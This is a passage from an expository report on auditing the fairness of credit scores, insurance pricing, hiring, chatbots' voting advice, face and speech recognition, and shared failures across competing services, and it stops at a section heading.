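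The more accurate model for young people depends on the outcome the agency measures. When the outcome was having any bad account, people under 30 did 3.3 percentage points better than VantageScore predicted and 1.5 points worse than TransRisk predicted. When it was the share of accounts that went bad, VantageScore's predictions were nearly right and TransRisk's were too favourable by 2.8 points. An agency has to choose the outcome as carefully as the fairness measure, because the choice can favour a company that trained its model on the same outcome.

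### Whether a score means the same thing in every group

The Federal Reserve also tested whether each score was calibrated across groups. At each score, it compared the share of a group that got into serious difficulty with the share of everyone at that score, then averaged the differences. Serious difficulty meant being at least 90 days late on an account, or having a new debt-collection account or an adverse public record.

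All three scores predicted repayment difficulty well within every racial group. On average, though, they slightly overestimated Black borrowers' chances of repaying. Over the 18 months, 65.9% of Black people got into difficulty, while their TransRisk scores implied 60.3%. Asian people and recent immigrants did better than their scores implied.

These results do not settle whether the scores were fair. The files contained no information on wealth or employment, so the study could not measure how much of the difference came from causes such as job losses among people with few savings. Differences in loan types and interest rates explained almost none of it. Because far more Black borrowers got into difficulty, even a perfectly calibrated score would tend to give low ranks to a larger share of the Black borrowers who do repay; the same arithmetic was behind the COMPAS dispute.

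The comparison between models is also weak because only TransRisk existed before the outcomes did. On the broad measure of difficulty, the unexplained excess for Black people was 4.7 points with the bank's own model, 5.6 with TransRisk and 6.0 with VantageScore. The bank's model had the lowest figure, but its staff had fitted it to these same people and this same outcome. VantageScore's developers had used records from roughly the same period. For newly opened accounts, the three figures were nearly equal, at 3.2, 3.4 and 3.3 points. A fair comparison needs outcomes from after every company has finished its model.

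Some differences arose after the scoring, so an audit of the scores alone would have missed them. Black borrowers paid higher interest rates than white borrowers with similar scores, and the type of loan, the lender and the location explained only part of the gap. Lenders also seemed to refuse Black borrowers more often, although the study had to infer refusals from credit checks that led to no new account.

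### Testing whether variables stand in for race

A credit model that does not use race can still contain a variable that predicts default only because it is more common in one racial group. Suppose there are 1,000 white borrowers, of whom 10% default, and 1,000 Black borrowers, of whom 20% default. Suppose also that 200 of the white borrowers and 800 of the Black borrowers have used a finance company, which makes no difference to the default rate within either group. In the combined data, 18% of finance-company customers default and 12% of the others do. A model fitted to these data without race will therefore give lower scores to people who have used a finance company. If the developer fits the model only to white borrowers, the difference disappears and the variable gets no weight.

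The Federal Reserve refitted its own model using data only from white people. In a second version, it used everyone's data but included an adjustment for each race, which it left out when calculating the scores. In both versions, the average score of Black people rose by 0.1 points, and only about 2% of all people's scores changed by five points or more. The Federal Reserve concluded that the variables in its model were not acting as substitutes for race. Length of credit history did partly stand in for age, which slightly benefited young people.

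A variable passes this test if it predicts default within each racial group, no matter how much it lowers the average score of Black people or why their credit records are weaker. The result also applies only to the bank's own model. Some commenters had asked for audits of the major commercial models, but the developers' data no longer contained names or Social Security numbers, so matching it to race would have meant going back to the original sources. The bank judged this feasible for one or two models at most. It could compare commercial scores without seeing how the models worked, but it needed access to the models themselves to test their variables, so it used its own model instead. The study also did not include a score from FICO, the best-known developer.

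### Insurance scores and the dispute over the records

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did the insurance part of the study. American car insurers use scores based on credit history to predict claims, not missed payments. The FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) examined policies from July 2000 to June 2001 at five insurers that together had 27% of the market. Every policy had a score from the data company ChoicePoint, and a sub-sample also had one from Fair Isaac, the company behind FICO. The two scores led to similar conclusions.

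Customers with low scores cost insurers more. After the FTC controlled for age, driving history and other standard factors, insurers paid out 1.7 times as much for damage to other people's property on the lowest-scoring tenth of customers as on the highest-scoring tenth. Using scores raised predicted costs by 10% for Black customers and 4.2% for Hispanic customers, and lowered them by 1.6% for white customers and 4.9% for Asian customers.

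To estimate how much of this increase came from scores standing in for race, the FTC added race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to its statistical model. Scores then raised the predicted cost by 8.9% for Black customers, down from 10.0%, and by 3.5% for Hispanic customers, down from 4.2%. The FTC attributed these reductions, about a ninth and a sixth of the original increases, to the stand-in effect. It also tried but failed to build a score that predicted claims well with smaller differences between groups, and it could not determine why credit history predicts claims. Hawaii had already banned insurers' use of these scores by statute, and California and Massachusetts had effectively done so through their regulation of insurance rates.

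Critics afterwards argued mainly about where the records came from. The five insurers gave the FTC the same information they had supplied for an earlier database, which insurance trade associations had hired an actuarial firm to build for their own study. Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour voted against the report because she distrusted "the integrity of the underlying data set", insideARM reported. The Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer and Civil Rights Groups Reject Federal Report on Insurance Credit Scoring* (2007) called the study industry propaganda. In a joint statement quoted by the Honolulu Advertiser, the federation and three other groups compared the study to one on smoking that used data selected by tobacco companies.

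The critics had identified a real weakness, though it does not show that the results were wrong. The FTC weighted the data to resemble car owners nationally and obtained separate claims histories for the same people from the industry-wide database of ChoicePoint, which also sold the main score under test. The FTC could use those histories to find claims that an insurer had misreported, but not customers whom the insurers had left out. An agency can avoid this dispute by drawing the sample itself from the companies' complete files.

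The FTC describes a study in which the Texas insurance department examined six large insurers in 2004 and 2005, using each company's scoring model with that company's data. This can establish whether each score predicts claims, but differences between the insurers' results could come from either their customers or their models.

### FICO against VantageScore

A more recent comparison concerns mortgages. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders, have relied on the Classic FICO score since the late 1990s, according to Milliman's *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (2026). The Credit Score Competition Act of 2018 directed their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), to set up a process for validating and approving other models, according to Orrick's *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, and FHA announce new credit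 score models* (2026). FHFA has since approved two, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO Score 10T. Both use changes in a borrower's debts over 24 months instead of the debts on a single date.

Under the rule FHFA adopted in 2019, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac test how well each score ranks the risk of default on mortgages they have bought. They also have to assess the model's effect on fair lending and compare it with the model already in use, but the rule sets no maximum gap between groups. The developer has to certify that the model uses no variable that is based on a protected characteristic or highly correlated solely with one. This certification offers little protection, because hardly any variable is correlated with race and nothing else.

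In April 2026, FHFA's *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* (2026) announced the introduction of two new credit scores, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T, as a way to lower costs through competition. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac first rolled out VantageScore 4.0 to 21 approved lenders, according to MBA NewsLink's *FHFA, HUD Announce Next Steps for VantageScore 4.0, FICO 10T Adoption*. Other lenders still use Classic FICO, and FICO 10T will follow later, according to Freddie Mac's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative*.

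The data may be the most useful product for an outside auditor. Fannie Mae (2026) promised to publish the FICO 10T scores of borrowers whose loans it acquired between April 2013 and September 2025, and to extend the VantageScore 4.0 scores it had already published. Nunes (2026) reports in *GSEs Release Historical FICO 10T Data, Expand VantageScore 4.0 file* that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both released the data on 1 July. Researchers can now compare rival scores on the same loans and check them against repayment. The release depended on FICO first agreeing terms with both companies, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Inclusive Credit Scoring Nears Reality After FICO, FHFA Strike Agreement*.

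The public loan files do not include race, but many mortgage lenders, unlike most other lenders, have to record it. FHFA could therefore join the loan files with those records and repeat the Federal Reserve's comparison for the scores now entering use.

A comparison of credit scores on past loans would have to account for the files containing only approved loans. If lenders usually refuse anyone with a Classic FICO score below 620 but make exceptions for people with large deposits, the low scorers in the files are unusually safe borrowers. Classic FICO then looks worse at predicting default than it would among all applicants. Lenders did not use the new scores to choose these borrowers, so the selection distorts those scores' results less, which biases the comparison against Classic FICO. The files also omit applicants who were rejected because of their Classic FICO score but would have been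 approved under a new one.

### Compulsory benchmarking of European banks

Banks in the European Union may use their own models to calculate how much capital they need to absorb losses, but those that do must take part in an annual comparison run by the European Banking Authority (EBA). Each round has detailed rules. The EBA's *Draft Implementing Technical Standards on amending Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/2070* (2025) covers the financial instruments, timetable, instructions and reporting templates for the 2026 round.

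For market risk, the risk of losses when prices move, every bank values the same prescribed instruments and estimates how much it could lose on the same portfolios. The latest results, from the EBA (2026), cover the internal models of 43 banks in 13 countries. The banks' estimates of ordinary trading losses varied little by historical standards, but their estimates of losses under stressed conditions varied more. Supervisors looked into the outliers and accepted most of the banks' explanations.

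Credit risk is harder to compare because each bank's estimates reflect its own borrowers, so the EBA has to use statistical methods to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the customers. It found that the variation in banks' estimated probabilities of default declined between 2015 and 2024, and that differences in how often their borrowers had actually defaulted explained part of the remaining variation.

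The exercise shows that a public authority can make dozens of competing companies run their private models on the same set of cases every year, although it does not examine race or any other protected characteristic. The models stay at the banks, so the authority doesn't need copies of them or the computers to run them. A fairness regulator could similarly send lenders a file of loan applicants and require a decision and a price for each.

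Two features would need to change. European supervisors mainly look for banks that differ from the others, which would not expose a bias that all lenders share, like the racial gap in the three American credit scores. The banks also know the test cases in advance and report their own results. Bank supervisors can inspect the models behind a suspicious figure, but a fairness regulator without that power would need checks against manipulation like those described earlier.

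### Inferring race from names and addresses

The Social Security match gave the Federal Reserve unusually good data on race. Most auditors of American consumer lending have to infer it, since US law generally prohibits lenders from recording race outside mortgages. A common method, which lenders also use in their internal reviews, is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It combines two facts from the census: the racial make-up of people with a given surname, and where the members of each race live. For each race, it calculates

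share of people with the surname who belong to the race × share of that race's population who live in the neighbourhood

and divides the result by the total for all races. Suppose that half of the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and that a neighbourhood is home to one in 10,000 Black Americans and one in 50,000 white Americans. The two products are 0.5 × 0.0001 and 0.5 × 0.00002, a ratio of five to one. Someone with this surname in this neighbourhood has an 83% probability of being Black. The method assumes that, among people of the same race, surnames have nothing to do with where they live.

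The auditor can then count this person as 83% of a Black applicant and 17% of a white one, or simply label them Black. Either way, each group's average includes some people from the other group, which usually makes the gap look smaller. If there are only two groups and labelling mistakes are unrelated to the outcome, then

measured gap = true gap × (a + b − 1)

where a and b are the shares of people labelled white and Black whose labels are correct. If 95% of the white labels and 70% of the Black labels are right, a true gap of 10 points will appear as 6.5.

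The Federal Reserve's data show how much estimating race can distort the measured gap. It identified race from Social Security records and also estimated it from the racial make-up of each person's census block, a small area that may be only a few streets. This estimate is cruder than BISG because it ignores surnames. The gap in average TransRisk scores between white and Black people was 28.4 points with the records and 15.1 with the estimates. After the bank controlled for age, sex, marital status, estimated income and the average score in the area, the gap was 13.4 points with the records and 2.5 with the estimates. An auditor with only addresses could have concluded that these factors explained nearly all of the racial difference.

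Errors in race labels distort a comparison between companies less if they affect every company equally. When race was estimated from location, the gaps for the three credit scores were 15.1, 15.3 and 15.1 points. Each gap had shrunk by nearly half, so the models still tied. However, none of these models uses a person's address, and a model that does can distort the comparison.

Suppose an audit set has 900 white and 100 Black applicants, and 50 of the Black applicants live in entirely Black areas. The auditor labels those 50 people Black and everyone else white. Two companies each select 60% of white applicants and 49% of Black applicants, but Company A penalises people in Black areas.

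| | Black applicants selected, Black areas | Black applicants selected, elsewhere | True gap (points) | Measured gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 40% | 58% | 11 | 19.9 |
| Company B | 49% | 49% | 11 | 10.4 |

Company A appears almost twice as unequal as Company B, although their true gaps are the same.

The best remedy is to obtain recorded race for at least a random sample of the set and measure how the labelling mistakes relate to each company's decisions. Even official records may need guesswork. Until 1981, applicants for a Social Security card could describe themselves only as white, black or other. About 40% of the race data in the Federal Reserve's study dated from before the change, so its staff had to estimate which of the people it covered would have chosen Hispanic, Asian or Native American. They relied partly on ethnic categories that a marketing-data company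 had derived from people's names. The study's figures are therefore more reliable for Black and white people than for the other groups.

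## Tests of deployed services from outside, with constructed or recruited people

Anyone can ask a chatbot a question, request an insurance quote or apply for a job, so an agency can test the services that customers use on its common audit set without the companies' records or consent. The Dutch data protection authority did this before the October 2025 general election, when it asked four chatbots which parties suited a set of invented voters.

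### Voting advice in the Netherlands

*Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) identifies the four chatbots as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat. The authority wrote profiles of typical supporters of each party in parliament, gave each profile to every chatbot and asked for the three best-matching parties. It used StemWijzer and Kieskompas as a benchmark. These two established Dutch websites ask users about 30 questions and compare their answers with the parties' positions.

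In over 56% of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of the Greens and Labour, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP warns* (2025). The figure was over 80% for one unnamed chatbot, so the other three must have averaged about 48%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) splits the overall result into 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. The chatbots almost never put the Christian Democrats (CDA), the farmers' party BBB or two other small parties first, even for profiles that matched those parties' views exactly.

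Both favoured parties were popular. Parodi and Sterling (2025), in *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election*, report polls that gave them 20% and 16% of the vote. But the polls are the wrong yardstick, because the profiles were not a random sample of voters. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien describe an equal number of profiles for each party. With 15 parties in parliament, only 2 profiles in 15, or 13%, would then belong to the two favoured ones. Even if the chatbots recognised all of those correctly, the share of the other parties' profiles that they sent to the big two was at least

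(56% − 13%) ÷ (100% − 13%) = 49%

For the worst chatbot, the same calculation gives 77%. (Accounts of the total differ. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives 1,500 profiles, or 100 per party, while Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien give 200 per party. The calculation works with either.)

This test compares supporters of different parties rather than people of different races or sexes, but fairness is calculated the same way. The right answer for each profile is the party for which the authority wrote it. An auditor can therefore calculate how often a chatbot misplaces each party's supporters, and the difference between two parties is an error-rate gap. This gap harms voters, since a typical CDA supporter gets worse advice than a typical PVV supporter. It also harms the CDA, which may lose votes, with the number depending on how many people follow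 the advice. In a University of Amsterdam survey of over 1,000 Dutch citizens (2025), about one in ten said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, rising to 17% of those aged 18 to 34.

The right answers are less certain than in face recognition. If a voter agrees with one party on 22 of 30 statements and with another on 21, counting a single statement double can reverse the order. Recommending the second party to that voter would be a much smaller mistake than recommending the PVV to a Christian Democrat. Checking whether the right party is among the chatbot's top three would help distinguish small mistakes from large ones. The profiles were also unusually easy, because real voters often agree with one party on immigration and another on taxes. A chatbot that recommends the wrong party to a typical supporter is unlikely to do better with such voters, although in a real conversation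 it could ask questions.

### Why the chatbots favoured some parties

Joost van der Burgt, the authority's project manager, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that one party on the left and one on the right had drawn the votes from their parts of the political spectrum. He suggested that a system that predicts likely words will choose a party that seems safe. This is plausible, but the test did not examine causes. The explanation also fits poorly with how surprisingly often the chatbots recommended JA21, a fairly young right-wing party with less media coverage.

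A Danish test from early 2026 found a different pattern. The researchers built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a newspaper's election quiz and asked models from several companies to recommend a party. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), the models recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never ranked the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. The Moderates are a centre party, so the models were not simply favouring the two ends of the political spectrum.

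The Danish researchers also had the models answer the quiz. It placed all of them at the centre or to its left, yet they often recommended the right-wing Liberal Alliance. The Dutch test likewise found more recommendations for the PVV than for the left. The opinions a chatbot expresses are therefore a poor guide to the advice it gives, so an agency has to test the advice directly.

The Dutch authority called on providers to stop people from using their chatbots for voting advice. Van der Burgt wanted the chatbots to refuse, as they do when someone asks how to make a weapon. A chatbot that refuses everyone would pass any test for differences in how it treats political parties, but voters would lose whatever useful help it could have given. Whether refusal is better depends on how good the advice could become, which a fairness test does not measure.

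The test led the Dutch interior ministry to open talks with chatbot companies. By March 2026 it had met Anthropic and OpenAI, according to its letter to parliament, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026). The ministry acknowledged in a briefing note for the minister, *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026), that it had no means to ban or regulate AI voting aids. The authority carried out a second study before the March 2026 municipal elections and warned that chatbots ignored local parties, NL Times reported.

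Even without legal force, publicity can get operators to act, at least if they are small. Local media reported that an AI voting aid called keus.nl had misled voters, and its creator took it offline. The ministry's note describes complaints that such tools showed nonexistent parties and included issues outside the council's powers.

### What matched applications can prove

The Dutch profiles differed in many opinions at once. An auditor who changes only one characteristic can show that it caused a difference in treatment. The largest example is *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), for which Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. They randomly gave each applicant a distinctively Black or white name and recorded whether the employer got in touch.

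Each application could have gone out under either name. The causal effect of the name on one application is the difference between the employer's response to the two versions, but the researchers only ever see one response. Random assignment solves this for the average. Since chance alone decided which applications carried Black names, the two sets had similar work histories and qualifications, and so

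average effect of the name = contact rate with white names − contact rate with Black names

apart from sampling error. The effect was 2.1 percentage points. Real applicants can't give such a clean answer, because employers may be responding to differences in experience that the researcher does not know about.

An agency that published only an average for the whole market would have missed large differences between employers. The companies' true gaps had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, and the fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did about equally well overall, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

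Identifying which companies discriminate is harder than measuring the average gap. Each company received about 770 applications. If half carried each kind of name and employers answered about a quarter of them, the margin of error on one company's gap would be roughly six percentage points, three times the average gap. Sending both kinds of application to the same jobs narrows it somewhat. Kline and colleagues therefore controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of accused companies that are accused falsely. Holding this rate to 5%, they could identify 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, of which about one would be a false accusation. In *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024), they named 97 employers and sorted them into a few broad grades, since the data could not support an exact ranking.

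The experiment shows how a name affects one stage of hiring. It does not show whether software or a recruiter made the decision, so an agency could hold the employer responsible but not a particular software provider. A name can suggest social class as well as race. Because the applicants were invented and could not be hired, the researchers could not measure how many good workers each company turned away. They could show only that companies treated equally qualified applicants unequally.

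The result also depends on the quality of the invented applicants. Suppose a hiring model scores applicants out of 100, deducts five points for a Black name and selects everyone who reaches 70. Only applicants who would otherwise have scored between 70 and 75 are rejected because of the deduction. An auditor whose profiles would all score 85 without the deduction will find no difference, while one whose profiles would all score 72 will find that a Black name always leads to rejection, even though both tested the model correctly. To estimate the harm to real applicants, an auditor needs either profiles with roughly the same spread of quality as those applicants or access to the scores.

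### Car insurance in Italy

Insurance quotes are easier to test than job applications because they return a price within seconds. For *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance* (2021), Alessandro Fabris, Alan Mishler and colleagues entered details of invented drivers into a popular comparison website and collected the quotes. Some drivers differed only in sex or birthplace.

Both characteristics directly affected the price, despite national and international rules against using them. Birthplace affected prices more often, to the disadvantage of drivers born abroad or in certain Italian cities. In extreme cases, a driver born in Laos could pay €1,000 more than an otherwise identical driver born in Milan. The researchers repeated part of the test on one insurer's own website and found the same kind of effect, so the comparison site probably did not cause it.

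The design fits the legal question well. If the rules forbid insurers to use birthplace, it doesn't matter whether birthplace predicts claims, so the researchers' lack of claims data doesn't weaken the test, even if an insurer argues that people born in some places make more claims. The US Federal Trade Commission needed claims histories for its study of credit-based scores because it was asking whether a permitted variable was accurate.

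Few drivers in Italy were born in Laos, so the €1,000 figure is an extreme case rather than what a typical immigrant pays. To estimate the total harm, a regulator would weight the result for each birthplace by the number of drivers born there. Like name swaps in hiring, the matched profiles also miss indirect effects, such as higher prices in neighbourhoods where many immigrants live.

Fabris and colleagues also found that drivers with riskier profiles tended to see fewer quotes. Comparing only prices can mislead an auditor when quotes are missing. Suppose one insurer quotes €500 to both drivers in a pair, one born in Milan and the other abroad. A second insurer quotes €700 to the driver born in Milan and gives the other no quote. The driver born abroad then has a lower average quote, €500 rather than €600, but one fewer insurer to choose from. The auditor should compare prices only where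 an insurer quoted both drivers, and report the missing quotes separately.

### Real faces and voices

An auditor can invent a work history, but testing speech recognition requires real voices, and until recently testing face analysis required real photographs. No two real people differ only in the trait being studied, so the auditor has to compare groups. The advantage of these tests is that a human can usually determine the right answer, such as what a speaker said.

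The best-known test of this kind is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, classified them by sex and skin tone, and submitted them to services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's sex. The services misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women. With about 270 darker-skinned women, the margin of error was up to six percentage points, so chance could explain which of the two worst companies came last, but not the gap between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

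Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, after the first results became public, and added two companies. They published the new results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| | Errors on darker-skinned women, first test | Errors on darker-skinned women, second test | Errors on everyone, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
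| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three companies named in the first test improved greatly, and they did better than the two newcomers, Amazon and Kairos. This suggests that public comparison puts pressure on companies, but it does not prove it, because nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in the first test. If both made mistakes on 60% of darker-skinned women at the time of that test, they improved as much as the others without being named. An agency could settle the question by testing every company twice and publishing the first results for only a random half, although it would have to justify withholding the rest.

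Both tests also used the same photographs, so some of the improvement may be specific to those 1,270 people. Researchers can no longer check this by testing the same products on new faces, because IBM announced in 2020 that it was leaving the general face recognition business, and Microsoft said in 2022 that it would retire the feature that guessed a person's sex.

For speech recognition, Allison Koenecke, Andrew Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, compared systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They used almost 20 hours of recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, and matched the samples on age and sex. The usual measure is

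word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in a human transcript

If a person says 20 words and the software gets three wrong, leaves out two and adds one, the error rate is 6 out of 20, or 0.30. The average rate across the five companies was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft had the lowest rates, 0.27 and 0.15. Switching from a typical supplier to Microsoft would therefore have reduced mistakes but left the ratio between the groups almost unchanged, as with the credit scores the Federal Reserve studied.

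Average error rates understate the effect on users, because a transcript with a few mistakes is still readable. The researchers considered a transcript unusable if its error rate was above one half. The software produced unusable transcripts for 23% of the Black speakers' recordings and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

The auditors could not assign voices at random, so they had to consider other explanations for the gap. People talked about different things, so Koenecke and colleagues compared short phrases that Black and white speakers had both happened to say. The error rate was still about twice as high for Black speakers, which points to how the software processed their pronunciation rather than to their choice of words or grammar. Region could still account for some of the gap, because the white speakers all came from California and the Black speakers from the eastern United States. The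 sample also contains only 115 people, regardless of how many recordings the researchers cut from the interviews.

### Services that change

The results for faces and voices describe products from years ago. In *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) measured how quickly such results go out of date. They submitted the same images, texts and recordings to commercial services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and others at intervals between 2020 and 2022. Performance changed for over 60% of the 63 combinations of service and data set, and sometimes it got worse.

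One of the data sets contains 2,000 recordings of spoken digits by people with American, French and German accents. In 2020, Google's service was the least accurate of three on these recordings but had the smallest gap between accents. A year later its accuracy had risen by 20%, and the gap had grown. IBM's accuracy rose by 4% over the same year, but over a fifth of its answers changed, so the update had corrected some mistakes and introduced others. An agency that had tested only in 2020 would have given buyers outdated advice by 2021. A repeat test costs little if the agency keeps its recordings, as Chen and colleagues list prices of between $25 and $60 for 10,000 queries to the three speech services.

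Prices can change during a test. If an auditor submits all the drivers born in Milan on Monday and all those born abroad on Friday, a general price rise on Wednesday will look like discrimination. The auditor can prevent this by submitting both members of each pair at nearly the same time, in random order.

Language models also vary at random between queries, and an auditor can measure how much by submitting some identical profiles twice. Suppose that a service changes its answer for 60 of 1,000 identical pairs, 30 in each direction. The auditor then submits 1,000 pairs that differ only in the name. In 80 pairs only the applicant with the white name succeeds, and in 30 only the applicant with the Black name does. It would be wrong to conclude that the name changed the result for 110 people, because about 60 of those changes would have happened anyway. The net difference, (80 − 30) ÷ 1,000,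 or 5 points, is a fair estimate because the random changes cancel out. With b and c as the numbers of pairs that changed in each direction, and n as the number of pairs, its standard error is

SE = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) ÷ n

This comes to 1.0 point, which gives a margin of error of 2.0 points. Randomness therefore increases the number of pairs an auditor needs, but it doesn't bias the net difference.

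Many companies sell developers direct access to their models, which makes it easy to submit thousands of cases automatically. But the app that the public uses may add web search, safety filters or information about the user, so its answers can differ. An auditor who tests a model through developer access should repeat a sample of cases in the app.

### Staying unnoticed

A company can give an auditor special answers only if it recognises the auditor's requests. It might recognise them if, for example, a thousand insurance requests for the same car came from one computer in a day. Auditors can make a test less conspicuous by spreading requests over time and varying irrelevant details between pairs, while keeping the two members of each pair matched.

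Secret testing has drawbacks. Every fictitious job application takes up a recruiter's time, and a large test can crowd out real applicants if the employer interviews a fixed number of people. Many companies' terms of use also forbid automated requests or accounts in false names. A company that discovers the test can close the accounts before the test is complete and may threaten to sue. An academic or journalist has to take that risk unless the law protects outside testers, while a public agency may have powers of its own.

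An agency cannot test some decisions from outside at all. A lender usually checks an applicant's identity and credit history, so an invented person cannot get past those checks. The agency could recruit volunteers to apply under their own names, but they would differ in income and debts, and a rejected application can leave a mark on their credit records. For credit, outside tests therefore work best at early stages, such as advertised rates or a first enquiry. To test the final decision, the agency needs the lender's cooperation or the power to compel it.

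## Finding the people whom every company's system rejects

An error rate or a gap between groups describes one company's system, but people whom that system fails can often turn to another company. If one speech recogniser gets a person's words wrong, they can buy a different one, and a job applicant rejected by one employer can apply to another. Switching helps only if the companies' systems make mistakes on different people. An agency can check this by running every model on a common audit set.

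*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three firms that each wrongly reject two of the same ten excellent candidates.

| | Firm A rejects | Firm B rejects | Firm C rejects | Rejected by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mistakes | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 2 candidates |
| Different mistakes | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 5 and 6 | nobody |

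Three separate audits would report a false negative rate of 20% for every firm in both cases. Given only those figures, the share of good candidates whom all three firms reject could be anywhere from zero to 20%.

### The table of people by companies

Toups and colleagues start from a table with a row for each person and a column for each company. A cell contains 1 if the company's model gets that person wrong and 0 if it gets them right. The average of a column is the company's error rate. A row that contains only 1s is a systemic failure, and

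systemic failure rate = people whom every company gets wrong ÷ all people

If the agency doesn't know which decisions are correct, it can record rejections instead of errors and count the people whom every company rejects. This systemic rejection rate is weaker evidence of harm, because some of those people may be unqualified.

Inaccurate models will produce some systemic failures even if their mistakes have nothing to do with each other. To allow for this, the agency calculates how many to expect if the companies erred independently. With error rates f₁ to f_k for k companies, the chance that all of them get a person wrong is then

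expected rate = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k

If the three firms each wrongly reject 20% of good candidates and their mistakes are independent, all three will reject 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of those candidates. Among 1,000 good candidates, that is about 8 people, compared with 200 if the firms' mistakes were identical. The expected share of people whom exactly one or two firms get wrong is the sum of the probabilities of the possible combinations.

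The agency can report the excess as the ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate, a measure introduced in *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022), or as the difference between the two rates. Publishing both avoids confusion, because a ratio alone can make a rare problem look enormous. In the data that Toups and colleagues used, the observed rate on one easy set of recordings was about 200 times the expected rate but still only 0.2%. On a harder set, it was about five times the expected rate, which amounted to an extra 10% of all recordings.

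The systemic failure rate also falls as an agency adds companies, because a single success removes a person from the count. In 2025, *Monoculture or Multiplicity* compared 50 language models on six prediction tasks and found that people were rarely excluded by all of them, although the models resembled each other. But few people have 50 suppliers to choose from, so an agency could also report how many people fail with every company that has a sizeable share of the market.

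### Shared mistakes in nine commercial services

Toups and colleagues applied the method to records that Chen and colleagues had collected from commercial services between 2020 and 2022. They used the records of nine services on eleven data sets, which covered recognizing spoken commands, identifying emotions in photographs of faces, and judging whether a text was positive or negative. Three competing services had processed every case in each data set. The table gives four examples, with the expected rates calculated from the published error rates.

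| Data set | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong, expected | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Emotions in faces | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Chinese texts | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| English texts | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 0.2% | 2.1% |

The observed rate was higher than the expected rate in all eleven data sets, and it was often about half the error rate of the most accurate service. Someone whom the best service fails therefore has few alternatives. Of the spoken digits that Microsoft's service got wrong, 59% were also misidentified by both of its less accurate rivals. For Google's service, the least accurate of the three, the figure was 27%.

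These cases are recordings, photographs and texts, not people. A speaker whose recording all three services get wrong may succeed on a second attempt, so the rates don't show how many people the services shut out altogether.

The services' accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell over the three years, but even the improvements did little for the cases that every service got wrong. Toups and colleagues examined each occasion when a service's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point. On average, both rivals also failed on 27% of the cases the service could have corrected, but on only 10% of those it did correct. In an extreme example, Amazon's service for Chinese texts reduced its error rate by 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2021. It corrected 78 texts that both rivals had got wrong, but made new mistakes on 78 others that both had got wrong. An agency that tracked only error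 rates would have recorded clear progress, even though the number of systemic failures did not change.

Toups and colleagues also examined the diagnosis of skin lesions, where a patient might seek a second opinion. They compared two models with two dermatologists on 656 images with biopsy results. For the darkest skin tones, the share of images that both models got wrong was 8.2 percentage points higher than if their mistakes were independent, and for the lightest it was 1.5 points lower. A second opinion from the other model would therefore have been less useful to patients with dark skin, apart from any difference in the models' accuracy. Because the 656 images were split among three groups of skin tones, each figure could be off by several points.

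The dermatologists' mistakes overlapped even more than the models' did, but the overlap was similar for every skin tone. Replacing the software with doctors would therefore not have eliminated systemic failures.

### Whether difficult cases explain the pattern

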